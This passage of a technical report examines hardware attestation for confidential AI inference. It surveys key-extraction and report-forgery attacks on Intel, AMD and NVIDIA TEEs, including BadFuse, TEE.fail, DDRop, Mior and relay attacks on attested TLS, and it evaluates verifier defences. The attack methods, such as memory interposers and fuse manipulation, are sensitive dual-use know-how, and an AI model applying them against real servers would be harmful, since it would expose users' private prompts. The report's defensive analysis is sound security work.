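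AMD would have to enrol a key derived from s′, but first it would need proof that the request came from the real chip. Every key the chip could use for that proof comes from s. The attacker can make up a different seed and send an equally convincing request. Rewritable fuses would let the chip store a new secret, but AMD still wouldn't know whether the secret it was asked to enrol came from the chip or the attacker.

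AMD could accept the first request for each chip and treat a second one as an alarm. But this rule favours whoever controls the chip's network connection. In an inference service, that is the operator, who may well be the attacker.

Milan chips contain another enrolled secret, the one behind the older CEK, and AMD could in theory use the CEK to authenticate a new VCEK seed. But the SEV firmware can read the CEK's secret, so an attacker who can run code in that firmware, as Shen and Qin did, can copy both that secret and the VCEK seed.

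### Keys that do not come from the fuses

In two of the schemes described earlier, the attestation key does not come from the fused secret. After a factory reset, a Xeon server's PCK comes from new random platform keys. AMD's VLEK comes from a seed that AMD generates for a cloud provider.

Keys generated in the field and VLEKs both still depend on the fuses. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel has to register keys generated in the field. That registration, like the delivery of a VLEK, relies on a key derived from the chip's fuses. It would be more accurate to say that every attestation key either comes from the fused secret or depends on it for recognition or delivery.

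Intel's reset is nevertheless a real form of remote re-enrolment, as long as the thief lacks the processor's hardware key.

A new VLEK seed would likewise lock out thieves who had only the old VLEK. But the provider would have to exclude from the update any chip whose fused secret had leaked, because the package for that chip could expose the new key that the other servers share.

### Secrets in reserve and secrets added later

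Chip designers could prepare for a leak by including spare fuses. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for attested computing on edge devices, finds that a compromised root secret in fuses can't be revoked if the designers left no spare capacity. If the secret is in battery-backed memory, the device's provisioning service can erase it and write another, perhaps remotely if the hardware supports encrypted delivery. That delivery would need a key the attacker doesn't have, so the key can't depend on the leaked secret.

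An empty slot therefore has the same problem as a rewritable fuse. A slot that the manufacturer fills and enrols at the factory is more useful, provided nothing can read it until the chip needs it. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing digital identities, uses this principle. The owner of an identity prepares the next keys in advance and keeps them unexposed. If someone steals the current keys, the owner switches to the reserve keys, which the thief can't do.

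A processor could have a second fused secret behind a hardware lock, which would open only after an irreversible switch to the new identity. Premise 4 would then be false for that chip, and a remote update could restore trust. The reserve would survive an attack through firmware, but perhaps not one that reads fuses directly or takes over the boot ROM. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA describe no such reserve in the processors and GPUs discussed here. (NVIDIA's network chips have spare slots, but for certificate chains.)

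Designers could also put the second secret in another component. In *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022), a separate co-processor gives the attestation enclave a new signing key after each signature, while the public key stays the same. An attacker who steals all these signing keys still can't sign a new message. This works only if the server has the co-processor from the start and the co-processor's own secret stays safe.

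Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside processors and other chips, lets the owner add a secret after delivery. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. A Caliptra chip derives its original identity from a factory secret. The owner can program further random bits, called field entropy, into reserved fuses. The chip combines these bits with the factory secret to derive a second, local identity key, and the original identity key signs the new key's certificate.

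How much field entropy helps depends on when the leak happens and what it includes. If a thief copies the factory secret from the manufacturer's records and the owner then adds field entropy, the thief can't compute the chip's local key. But the thief can still generate another local key and certify it with the original identity key. A verifier can tell the two local keys apart only if it has a trustworthy record of the genuine one. If the thief reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, the thief probably has both the factory secret and the field entropy.

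When a cloud company owns the inference server, field entropy lets it protect itself against a leak at the factory. A customer who distrusts the company gains much less, because the company controls the programming and could register a local key it made itself. The customer would need an independent party to record the key when the server is installed.

### Re-enrolment with someone at the machine

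Unlike a network message, a technician can provide evidence that a new key belongs to a particular processor. The chip generates a new secret, and the technician reads out the public key and signs a statement that it belongs to that processor. The manufacturer then certifies the key.

The chip has to store the new secret somewhere that the leaked secret doesn't protect. A Xeon server's flash memory is unsuitable because an operator who has a processor's hardware key can decrypt the new platform keys stored there as soon as the technician leaves. Battery-backed memory or spare fuses inside the processor would avoid this problem, but the manufacturer has to include them in the design.

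The technician also has to be sure that the public key came from the processor. The operator's motherboard and firmware sit between the technician and the chip, and either could substitute a public key whose private half the operator holds. No signature from the chip would expose the substitution, because the operator can produce the same signatures. It would be safer to move the processor to a trusted board with known firmware, but that is close to sending it back to the factory and might well cost more than a replacement chip.

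Someone other than the manufacturer could do this work, since Intel's design allows for other registration services. A server can use only one at a time, because the service receives the server's platform keys. To switch, the operator has to delete those keys and generate new ones. A service that inspected machines in person could apply stricter rules than Intel's, but verifiers would have to accept its certificates, and today they rely on Intel's root.

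None of the three vendors appears to offer re-enrolment in person. Intel instead suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they physically control. A client could then reject a quote signed with a key stolen from someone else's server. It would still have to trust the platform owner about the owner's own servers.

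## What happened when keys were extracted or reports forged

Researchers have extracted fused secrets from AMD's server processors and certified keys from Intel's. They have also made genuine chips sign false reports without extracting any key. Most of these attacks date from 2025 and 2026, and several worked on machines with fully updated firmware.

### The fused seed of AMD's Milan processors

Researchers had extracted the older CEK from first-generation EPYC chips by 2019. Two years later Buhren and colleagues disturbed a chip's supply voltage during start-up, which made it accept firmware that AMD had not signed. They gave this firmware the highest possible version number, so the boot ROM passed it a value equivalent to the seed. Shen and Qin write that the method worked on three generations of AMD's processor design, up to and including Milan. But an attacker normally has to open the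 server to use it, and AMD doesn't promise protection against that.

Shen and Qin recovered the Milan seed in 2026 using only software. The attack requires full control of the host and a way to write to the flash memory that holds the BIOS. They wrote to it through the board's management controller, a small computer for remote administration, so a data centre employee could presumably do the same without being on site. They tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and published their code.

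MilanLaunchy, one part of the attack, gives the attacker control of the security processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted code, so an attacker who changes the decryption key can change what the chip runs while the signature stays valid. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details, and Shen and Qin were the first to exploit it. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also compare the decrypted code with a signed hash, which blocks MilanLaunchy.

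BadFuse uses that control to recover the seed, whose fuses the firmware can program but not read. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One uses an undocumented group of fuses that can hold the hash of an alternative public key. Once those fuses hold the hash of the attacker's key, the boot ROM accepts firmware that the attacker has signed as version 255 and passes it the top of the VCEK hash chain. The other is to program the seed's fuses and infer each bit from whether the chip's VCEK changes.

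Programming the seed's fuses eventually sets every bit of the chip's seed to 1, so the chip loses the identity that AMD certified. Only the attacker, who has a copy of the original seed, can still sign under that identity.

AMD's public response addresses MilanLaunchy but doesn't mention BadFuse. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security brief from May 12, AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is not possible on newer firmware. That is true, but the operator chooses which firmware to install, and Milan's boot ROM still accepts the old release.

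In its private reply about BadFuse, AMD said it saw no need for action, but it did not claim that the attack falls outside its threat model. That claim would have been hard to defend, because AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile.

Any Milan server is therefore still exposed to an operator who wants its seed. Shen and Qin think AMD may have built write protection for these fuses but not enabled it. Even if an update could enable it, a dishonest operator wouldn't install the update. Clients can easily refuse all Milan reports because each AMD product line has its own root key. Shen and Qin claim their result only for Milan, and AMD has not said whether it write-protects the fuses in later processors.

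### An Intel key that protects other keys

On March 31, 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from a computer with an Intel Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) responded a week later, saying that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key, which implies that Gemini Lake chips store the SGX key in encrypted form.

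Encrypting a chip's secret before storing it should help against someone who reads the fuses directly, for example under a microscope. The protection is weaker if many chips use the same wrapping key, as the word "global" suggests. An attacker who has the wrapping key from one chip would then need only the encrypted value from another chip to learn its SGX key.

Intel says the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current updates and recommended settings, and that he exploited vulnerabilities dating back as far as 2017. It says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its refreshed version, sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron processors. TDX is not affected, according to Intel, so this key does not put inference services that rely on TDX at risk.

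Intel advises computer makers to lock down their firmware settings, and it is updating its attestation service so that results for the affected processors refer to an existing security advisory. The remedy doesn't include a new secret for these chips. One of the affected models has passed the end of Intel's normal servicing period.

### Attestation keys read from memory traffic

The attacks on Intel's server keys exploit the way server processors encrypt memory, not the fuses. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. Someone who watches the memory traffic can't decrypt it but can recognise repeated values.

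Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs didn't have this weakness, but they protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some of the older guarantees so that the server design could protect up to 1 TB.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited the repetition in WireTap, published in 2025. They fitted a passive interposer, which records memory traffic without changing it, and built a dictionary that matched encrypted values with known contents. The attack worked on third-generation Xeons, which use the older DDR4 memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* lists blockchain, cloud and financial services among the users affected. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also worked on third-generation Xeons. Its interposer redirects memory accesses so that an attacker can read and write SGX-protected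 memory. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either method against SGX attestation keys.

In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to steer the target data onto the monitored memory module. The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel says the attack also applies to fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

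The researchers extracted the PCK from a Xeon machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date by observing a single signing operation. They used the PCK to certify their own attestation keys, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

The researchers tried their forged reports on software already in use. One target was BuilderNet, a system in the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, where a dishonest operator could have read users' pending transactions and traded ahead of them. Another was dstack, the component that Phala and other inference providers build on. The researchers ran a chat interface for a language model on dstack without any TEE protection, and it also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a borrowed GPU report.

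The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential with SGX. Instead of targeting the PCK, they read the application's own private key from memory, which gave them the master key for the whole network. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this attack.

Their result on AMD was narrower. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM, but they did not extract the VCEK. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, did not prevent this because the interposer reads the memory bus directly. This is still serious for an inference client, because the VM's own private key, which protects the prompts, is in the same kind of encrypted memory. An operator with an interposer might recover that key without forging a report.

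Neither vendor has offered a fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update can't change how the processor encrypts memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a software or firmware fix for their attack. Intel can revoke a stolen PCK when it learns of one, as it did in November 2025, but anyone with the same equipment can extract another key from another server.

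### False reports with genuine signatures

An attacker can also forge a report without extracting the key, by getting the chip's own firmware to sign one with a false measurement.

#### DDRop

Memory encryption on current servers doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't tell whether the data it decrypts is the latest version. Fortanix had earlier warned Intel of a possible attack that replays old data through an interposer. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) demonstrated such an attack in September 2026. It discards selected writes so that the memory keeps its old contents.

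The parts for DDRop's interposer cost $159, not counting development and labour. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an administrator might notice. An attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, provided the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS.

On Intel TDX, the researchers interfered with the tables that determine which physical memory a confidential VM can reach. The attacker's VM could then read and write memory anywhere in the server, including the record that holds its launch measurement. The researchers replaced this measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module then returned a valid report for a VM whose software the client had never approved.

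The DDRop researchers also switched a victim's VM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy its memory in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the VM kept running afterwards with its attestation status unchanged. The switch to debug mode worked only in TDX's default integrity mode, while forging the measurement also worked in the stricter optional mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

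#### Mior and related attacks on AMD

Mior, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, forges AMD attestation reports without an interposer. When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor fills in a table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The team's own summary, XCA's *Mior* (2026), explains that the attack diverts these writes to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's checks still pass, but part of the real table stays uninitialised and the hypervisor can alter it.

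The team used this to read and change the memory of a confidential VM, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. An AI server contains several GPUs, so its operator may already meet the last condition, although the team doesn't say whether data centre GPUs would work.

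The researchers tested only one processor model, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable but had no setup to test them. AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior from August 12, 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in December. Operators then have to wait for their server maker to release a BIOS update.

Mior is the latest in a series of attacks on the way AMD's security processor and main processor cores share memory:

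- Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, corrupted the same ownership table during start-up and faked attestation.
- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *Fabricked* (2026) did so by misrouting the writes that set up the table. AMD has fixed the flaw, but Mior exploits a different one.
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, attacked the same internal network that connects the parts of the processor. AMD accepted that the flaw was within its threat model and published an advisory in May 2026.
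- XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can make the security processor and the main cores see different memory contents, then read and write inside a fully attested VM.

Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, steals data but doesn't forge reports. It lets a hypervisor read parts of a VM's saved state from the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, though they had modified the VM to pause at the right moment. The project's website, *SKYFALL*, also describes recovering decrypted microcode but doesn't mention recovering attestation keys. AMD lists a microcode fix.

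### Why the repairs differ

| Attack | What the attacker can put in a report | Where the attacker can sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadFuse | Any measurement and any firmware version | Any computer | Reject the chip or the whole Milan line |
| WireTap, TEE.fail | Any measurement, with processor versions that match the stolen key's certificate | Any computer | Revoke the key, secure the server and register it again |
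| DDRop | A false measurement, with the real versions | The server with the interposer | Physical security now, and new memory protection in later chips |
| Mior, Fabricked | A false measurement, with the real versions | A server with vulnerable firmware | Install the fix and raise the minimum version |

TCB recovery works against Mior because the attacker never gets the signing key and relies on AMD's firmware to sign the report. Once AMD fixes the flaw under a higher version number, an unpatched server can't sign as the new version.

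For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives verifiers a minimum SEV firmware version of 28 for Genoa and 5 for Turin. For Milan it is 29, together with a flag that shows the fix is present. A verifier that enforces these minimums rejects servers without the fix, and it doesn't need to revoke anything because no key has leaked.

This doesn't work against DDRop, because the attack succeeds on servers that already have the latest firmware. Intel might be able to change the TDX module so that it no longer relies on the writes that DDRop discards. But the memory encryption hardware doesn't guarantee freshness, so an attacker could look for other writes to discard. A lasting fix probably needs processors that can detect old data.

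DDRop does less damage than TEE.fail in one respect. A forger using DDRop needs the server for every false report and can't make more once someone finds and removes the interposer, whereas a forger with a stolen PCK no longer needs the server. An operator who finds an interposer should still register the server again, because someone who could read memory so freely may also have copied keys.

### One stolen key for a whole service

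Suppose a company advertises private inference and runs 500 GPU servers, none of them in confidential mode. It also owns one used Xeon server and has extracted its PCK. The company uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, then writes a small program that holds both keys.

When a client connects to any of the 500 servers, the program supplies a forged quote, the server adds a borrowed GPU report, and the company can read the client's prompt. The Xeon itself can stay switched off. An ordinary processor can sign thousands of these quotes a second, so one program is enough for all the clients.

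Every quote comes with the same Xeon's certificate. A client sees only its own session, so it has no reason to find this strange. Clients who compared certificates might notice that a service with the traffic of 500 servers always presents the same one, but the company could avoid this by extracting keys from a few more Xeons.

The weakness comes from the client's rule, which is to accept any genuine chip in good standing. Suppose a client accepts M chips and each has a small, independent chance p that somebody has its key. The chance that at least one usable key is in the wrong hands is

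1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

If a client accepts any of a million chips, and each chip's key has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 63%. For a client that accepts only 500 particular chips, it is 0.05%. Both figures are illustrative, and the first is probably too low because keys don't leak at random. An attacker can buy a suitable server second-hand and work on it at home.

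A key stolen from one company's server could endanger another company's clients, if the thief can also intercept their connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a family of protocols that combine attestation with the encryption used on the web. The researchers found that an attacker could silently divert a client's connection from a legitimate server to a compromised machine, because the protocols check which software is running but not which server it runs on. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

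Someone who steals an attestation key can imitate the service from then on, but can't use the key to decrypt conversations recorded earlier. A genuine confidential VM encrypts its sessions with randomly generated keys, which nobody can compute from the attestation key. Attacks that read a running VM's memory, such as Skyfall or TEE.fail on AMD, can expose those session keys.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' promises

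Intel and AMD respond to every interposer attack by saying they never promised to stop it. AMD points to a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that lists such attacks as out of scope, and Intel urges customers to protect their servers physically. Both vendors have been open about these limits, which have a technical reason, since stronger protection on Intel's older processors covered far less memory.

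The researchers answer that many customers use the technology for a purpose the vendors exclude. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, similarly explains that TEEs are appealing because they separate the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it.

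The Hacker News (2025) describes the TEE.fail interposer as built from off-the-shelf electronics, and DDRop needs only brief physical access, although companies that build on TEEs have often argued that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that the people who could get such access include technicians with access to the racks and anyone who handles the server in transit, and that law enforcement could compel a data centre to allow it.

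The two sides largely agree on the facts. TEE.fail itself tells users to make sure they trust their cloud. That advice is workable when an AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the AI company's staff can't reach the machines and the client can decide to trust the cloud provider's guards. When the inference provider keeps the servers in its own building, following the advice means trusting that provider, and a valid quote from any genuine chip then adds little protection against the provider.

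A vendor's threat model is also a poor guide to which flaws the vendor will repair. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access and that AMD places outside its threat model, but AMD began releasing mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. BadFuse needs no physical access and falls within the model, yet AMD has announced no repair. Repair seems to depend more on whether new firmware can fix the flaw on chips that customers already have.

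## How verifiers can depend less on one fused key

A verifier can't repair a chip whose key has leaked, but it can accept only some of the genuine chips in good standing, ask a second party for evidence, or limit what an accepted report gives access to. None of these measures requires new processors, though most require the client to trust someone besides the chip's maker.

### Lists of accepted chips

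Attestation evidence normally includes an identifier for the processor. Intel puts it in the PCK certificate, and AMD puts it in the report and the VCEK certificate. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that runs the servers builds a list of these identifiers by signing a certificate for each one. A verifier does its usual checks, then looks for a certificate from that organisation that matches the identifier in the evidence. In tests on TDX, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds.

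The list of chip identifiers works because the vendor's certificate links each key to one chip's identifier. Someone who steals a key can sign a report containing any measurement, but can't make the report appear to come from a different chip. AMD's VLEK is an exception because a provider's servers share it, so a client that relies on a list should require a report signed with the VCEK, which is specific to one chip.

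Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or a service acting for it signs the statement, and clients have to obtain the signer's root certificate separately. An SGX factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which cancels its old endorsements. Apart from that reset, the draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. It recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool defaults to five years.

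POE is at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first release of the tool, which extracted identifiers from certificates and quotes.

A list of the inference company's chips lets a verifier reject keys stolen from other people's servers, but not a key that the company extracts from one of those chips.

### A leak off the list and a leak on it

A service could tell its clients to accept only 200 listed processors. Suppose someone then extracts the PCK from an unlisted Xeon bought second-hand and forges a quote with the service's measurement. The signatures would be valid, so a client that accepts any genuine chip would send its prompt, but a client that checks the list would find an unknown identifier and stop. This check works even if the service doesn't know about the theft and Intel hasn't revoked anything.

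At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, the chance that a usable key has leaked is about 0.02% for these 200 chips, compared with 63% for a million. But the list covers only processors, so a stolen GPU identity key would still work unless the service also listed its GPUs. A thief with Intel's certification keys could also certify a new key under a listed identifier.

Now suppose the leaked key belongs to one of the 200. Every client accepts the forgeries, including clients that the service would have sent to another server, because each client accepts any listed chip. An outside thief still has to intercept the connections, but the operator doesn't.

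Once the service learns of the theft, it removes the processor's identifier from its list and continues with the other 199. Clients reject the forgeries as soon as they fetch the new list, even if Intel has not yet revoked the certificate. If the thief has only the PCK, the service can reset the server, register it again and list its new identifier. If the chip is an AMD Milan processor and the thief has its seed, the service has to replace the processor. In either case, the prompts that clients already sent to the forger remain exposed.

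### Public logs of attestation reports

The service may never learn of the theft, because forged reports go to clients and leave no trace on its machines. A public log could expose the forgeries. Clients would refuse any report that wasn't in the log, and the service would compare the entries for its chips with its own records. An entry that none of its servers produced would reveal the theft. Website owners use a similar system to look for certificates that someone else obtained in their name.

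The log wouldn't stop the first forgery. It also wouldn't expose an operator that forges reports with a key from its own server, since nobody else has the records to compare. Clients would have to trust whoever runs the log not to show different entries to different people, or rely on outside witnesses to compare copies.

No large inference service appears to publish every attestation report. The audit design by Schnabl and colleagues logs the results of safety tests, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public store of signed firmware measurements for its confidential VMs. These records help clients judge software but would not reveal a second party using a chip's key.

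### Evidence that a chip is in a data centre

Interposer attacks require physical access to the machine, so a client has reason to ask where it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use "Proof of Cloud" to mean cryptographic evidence that a confidential VM runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. POE is one form of this evidence.

Another check is already available on Google Cloud. A verifier takes the platform identifier from the PCK certificate and looks it up in a public registry. The entry gives the machine's zone and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also places a hash of the customer's project number, zone and VM number in the TDX quote, which ties a genuine quote to one VM. But someone with a stolen key from a registered machine could write the same hash into a forged quote.

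Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for Ethereum, has added Google's registry to its verification library. Flashbots would prefer POE, which any hosting provider could adopt, but uses the registry because it works today.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to do this without depending on a single cloud provider. Several organisations jointly manage a signed registry, where they can add entries but can't quietly rewrite old ones. According to Sakurai, members admit a machine by majority vote after measures such as seeing it in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. The effort is small so far. In December 2025 zkVerify (2025), a participant, was still waiting for a sixth machine. The alliance's *verifiers* software checks only Intel attestations, through an interface run by Phala, which is itself an inference provider.

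All these records can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. With Intel's default, that could take five years.

### A second signature from the cloud provider

A verifier can also require a report signed with a key that doesn't come from the processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) introduced a design for this called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from a TPM. Cloud providers often supply a virtual TPM, which is software they run for each VM. The TPM and the confidential VM record overlapping measurements of start-up, and the verifier checks that the measurements match. The confidential VM's evidence also contains a hash of the TPM's key, so the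 verifier can detect a careless attempt to combine reports from two machines.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key then also needs the provider's signature. This helps only if the second signature covers the VM's public key. Otherwise the attacker could forge a quote to match a TPM report from a rented server, much as the TEE.fail researchers borrowed a GPU report.

The verifier now has to trust the cloud provider and, if the design uses a physical TPM, the TPM's manufacturer. TPMs have also had flaws, including one that attackers could exploit without physical access. Sakurai cites delays of about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds for one from a virtual TPM, which users would notice if the client waited for a report before every prompt.

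Google certifies the keys of its virtual TPMs, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists virtual TPM reports alongside reports signed by Intel and AMD hardware. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a key service that checks both a TDX quote and Google's virtual TPM before it releases keys.

### Verifying one machine and encrypting to another

Even if the right chip signed the report, the client still has to verify that its encrypted connection ends at that chip. Research on attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, which SC Media reported in July 2026, shows how this check can fail.

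A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. Many attested versions of TLS send the attestation report during this handshake. Sardar's team found two kinds of attack.

In the first attack, diversion, the attacker steers the client from the intended machine to another running the same approved software, perhaps a server with an interposer in the attacker's own building. The attestation report is genuine and the software is correct, so the client notices nothing. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard.

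The other is a relay, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The client sends its challenge n to what it believes is the service, but the attacker receives it.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine confidential VM and passes on n.
3. The VM signs a valid report for n, and the attacker forwards it to the client.
4. The client accepts the report, finishes the handshake with the attacker and encrypts its prompt with keys the attacker shares.

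The attacker can pass the prompt on to the genuine VM and return its answer, so the service seems to work normally.

This version of the attack succeeds when the report covers only the challenge. If the report also covers the server's public key, as in d = H(n, pk), the attacker needs the private key for pk. The seven unsuccessful bindings mentioned earlier used challenges, public keys, an early session value or a mix of these. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* using ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. Cocos AI, Contrast and Meta's AI service used both the challenge and the public key.

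Sources disagree about how easily an attacker could get that private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says it takes physical access or an advanced attack that leaks data from the processor. Sardar and colleagues add that bad random numbers could also expose the key. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. If a VM generated its TLS key from such values, an attacker might be able to guess it.

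| System | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI | Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 affected |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory in July, still vulnerable in September |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September |
| Privasys's confidential computing software | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | Archived in July |

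Sardar and colleagues made the September assessments. That same month, Meta was bringing Private Processing to its glasses, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026). In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) listed two more critical flaws in older versions of Privasys's software, with fixed versions available.

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake and including a value derived from the session's shared secret. If e is that value, the report would contain

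d = H(n, pk, e).

In a relay, the attacker has one session with the VM and another with the client, and the two sessions have different secrets. The VM signs the e of its session, but the client calculates a different e for its own, so the check fails.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting that the server's temporary handshake key originated inside the protected VM, and holding back the client's data until that check succeeds. Sakurai argues that a chip list also helps, because diversion to another machine does little harm if that machine is also in a guarded building. This argument assumes that TLS keys leak only through physical attacks, but bad random numbers can also expose them.

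In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for the confidential computing company Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) stresses that the flaw is in the link between attestation and connection, not in the hardware root of trust. This is correct, and it means that fixing the link won't stop someone who has stolen an attestation key, because they can calculate the right e and sign it.

### Agreement between vendors

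A client could send the same prompt to an Intel server and an AMD server and compare the answers. An attacker who had broken only one vendor's attestation could then no longer change an answer without the client noticing. The client would have to tolerate small differences, since rounding can make the same model produce different text on different hardware.

This weakens privacy, because both machines receive the prompt and an attacker needs a key from only one of them to read it. Blockchains have the same limitation. Allen and colleagues note that having many computers agree on a result doesn't by itself keep the data confidential.

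Splitting a secret between vendors works better for stored keys. An Intel machine and an AMD machine could each hold half of the key that decrypts a model's weights, so an attacker who broke into one would learn nothing useful. But if both machines release their halves to any server with a valid Intel quote, an attacker can still get the whole key by forging one Intel quote. To prevent this, the receiving server would also need to present evidence from two roots. No major inference service appears to use either arrangement, and neither hides a prompt from the machine that processes it.

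### Secrets that unlock less

Services can also limit what an attacker gains from a forged report. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a key service that derives a separate storage key for each workload on each server. Before releasing a key, the service checks a signed proof of the workload's identity that includes an expiry time. A forger who obtained a storage key for one server couldn't use it to read data stored on the others. Clients still have to trust the key service, which runs in its own TEE and so depends on another attestation key.

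Phala had a related safeguard when WireTap named it among the potential victims of forged SGX quotes. A fixed group of approved machines held its master key, and Phala (2025) reported that no machine had joined the group since deployment. An attacker therefore couldn't obtain the key with a forged quote alone. Phala then moved from SGX to TDX, which it described as hardened against physical attacks on the memory bus. TEE.fail broke TDX attestation the following month.

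Short lifetimes protect stored data and credentials much better than they protect prompts. A client that accepts a forged report sends its prompt immediately, and a later expiry can't undo the disclosure.

### What it costs to identify chips

Most of these measures require servers to reveal lasting identifiers. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who sees an identifier repeatedly can track the machine, and that an endorsement also reveals the machine's owner. Competitors could count identifiers to estimate the size of a company's fleet. A factory reset stops this tracking, but the operator then has to register and list the server again.

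A client that looks up a chip in Google's registry each time it connects also loses some privacy, because Google can see the client's network address and which machine it is about to use. The client can avoid this by downloading a list in advance or by having the server send a signed endorsement with its quote.

For a commercial inference service, these drawbacks seem small compared with the protection against keys stolen elsewhere. Its customers already know which company they are paying, and the company can reset its servers when it installs them. The drawbacks are much greater for open networks, which use attestation so that strangers can contribute machines. Large clouds can easily vouch for their own servers, while a small host has to persuade someone else to vouch for its machines. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations share the decision whether to vouch for a machine,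 but a majority of them can still keep it out.

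## Post-quantum signatures on chips already made

Every theft described so far required access to a chip, its memory traffic or a vendor's records. A large quantum computer would remove that requirement, because it could compute a private attestation key from the public key in the chip's certificate. To prevent this, vendors have to replace the signature algorithms, including those in processors and GPUs already in service.

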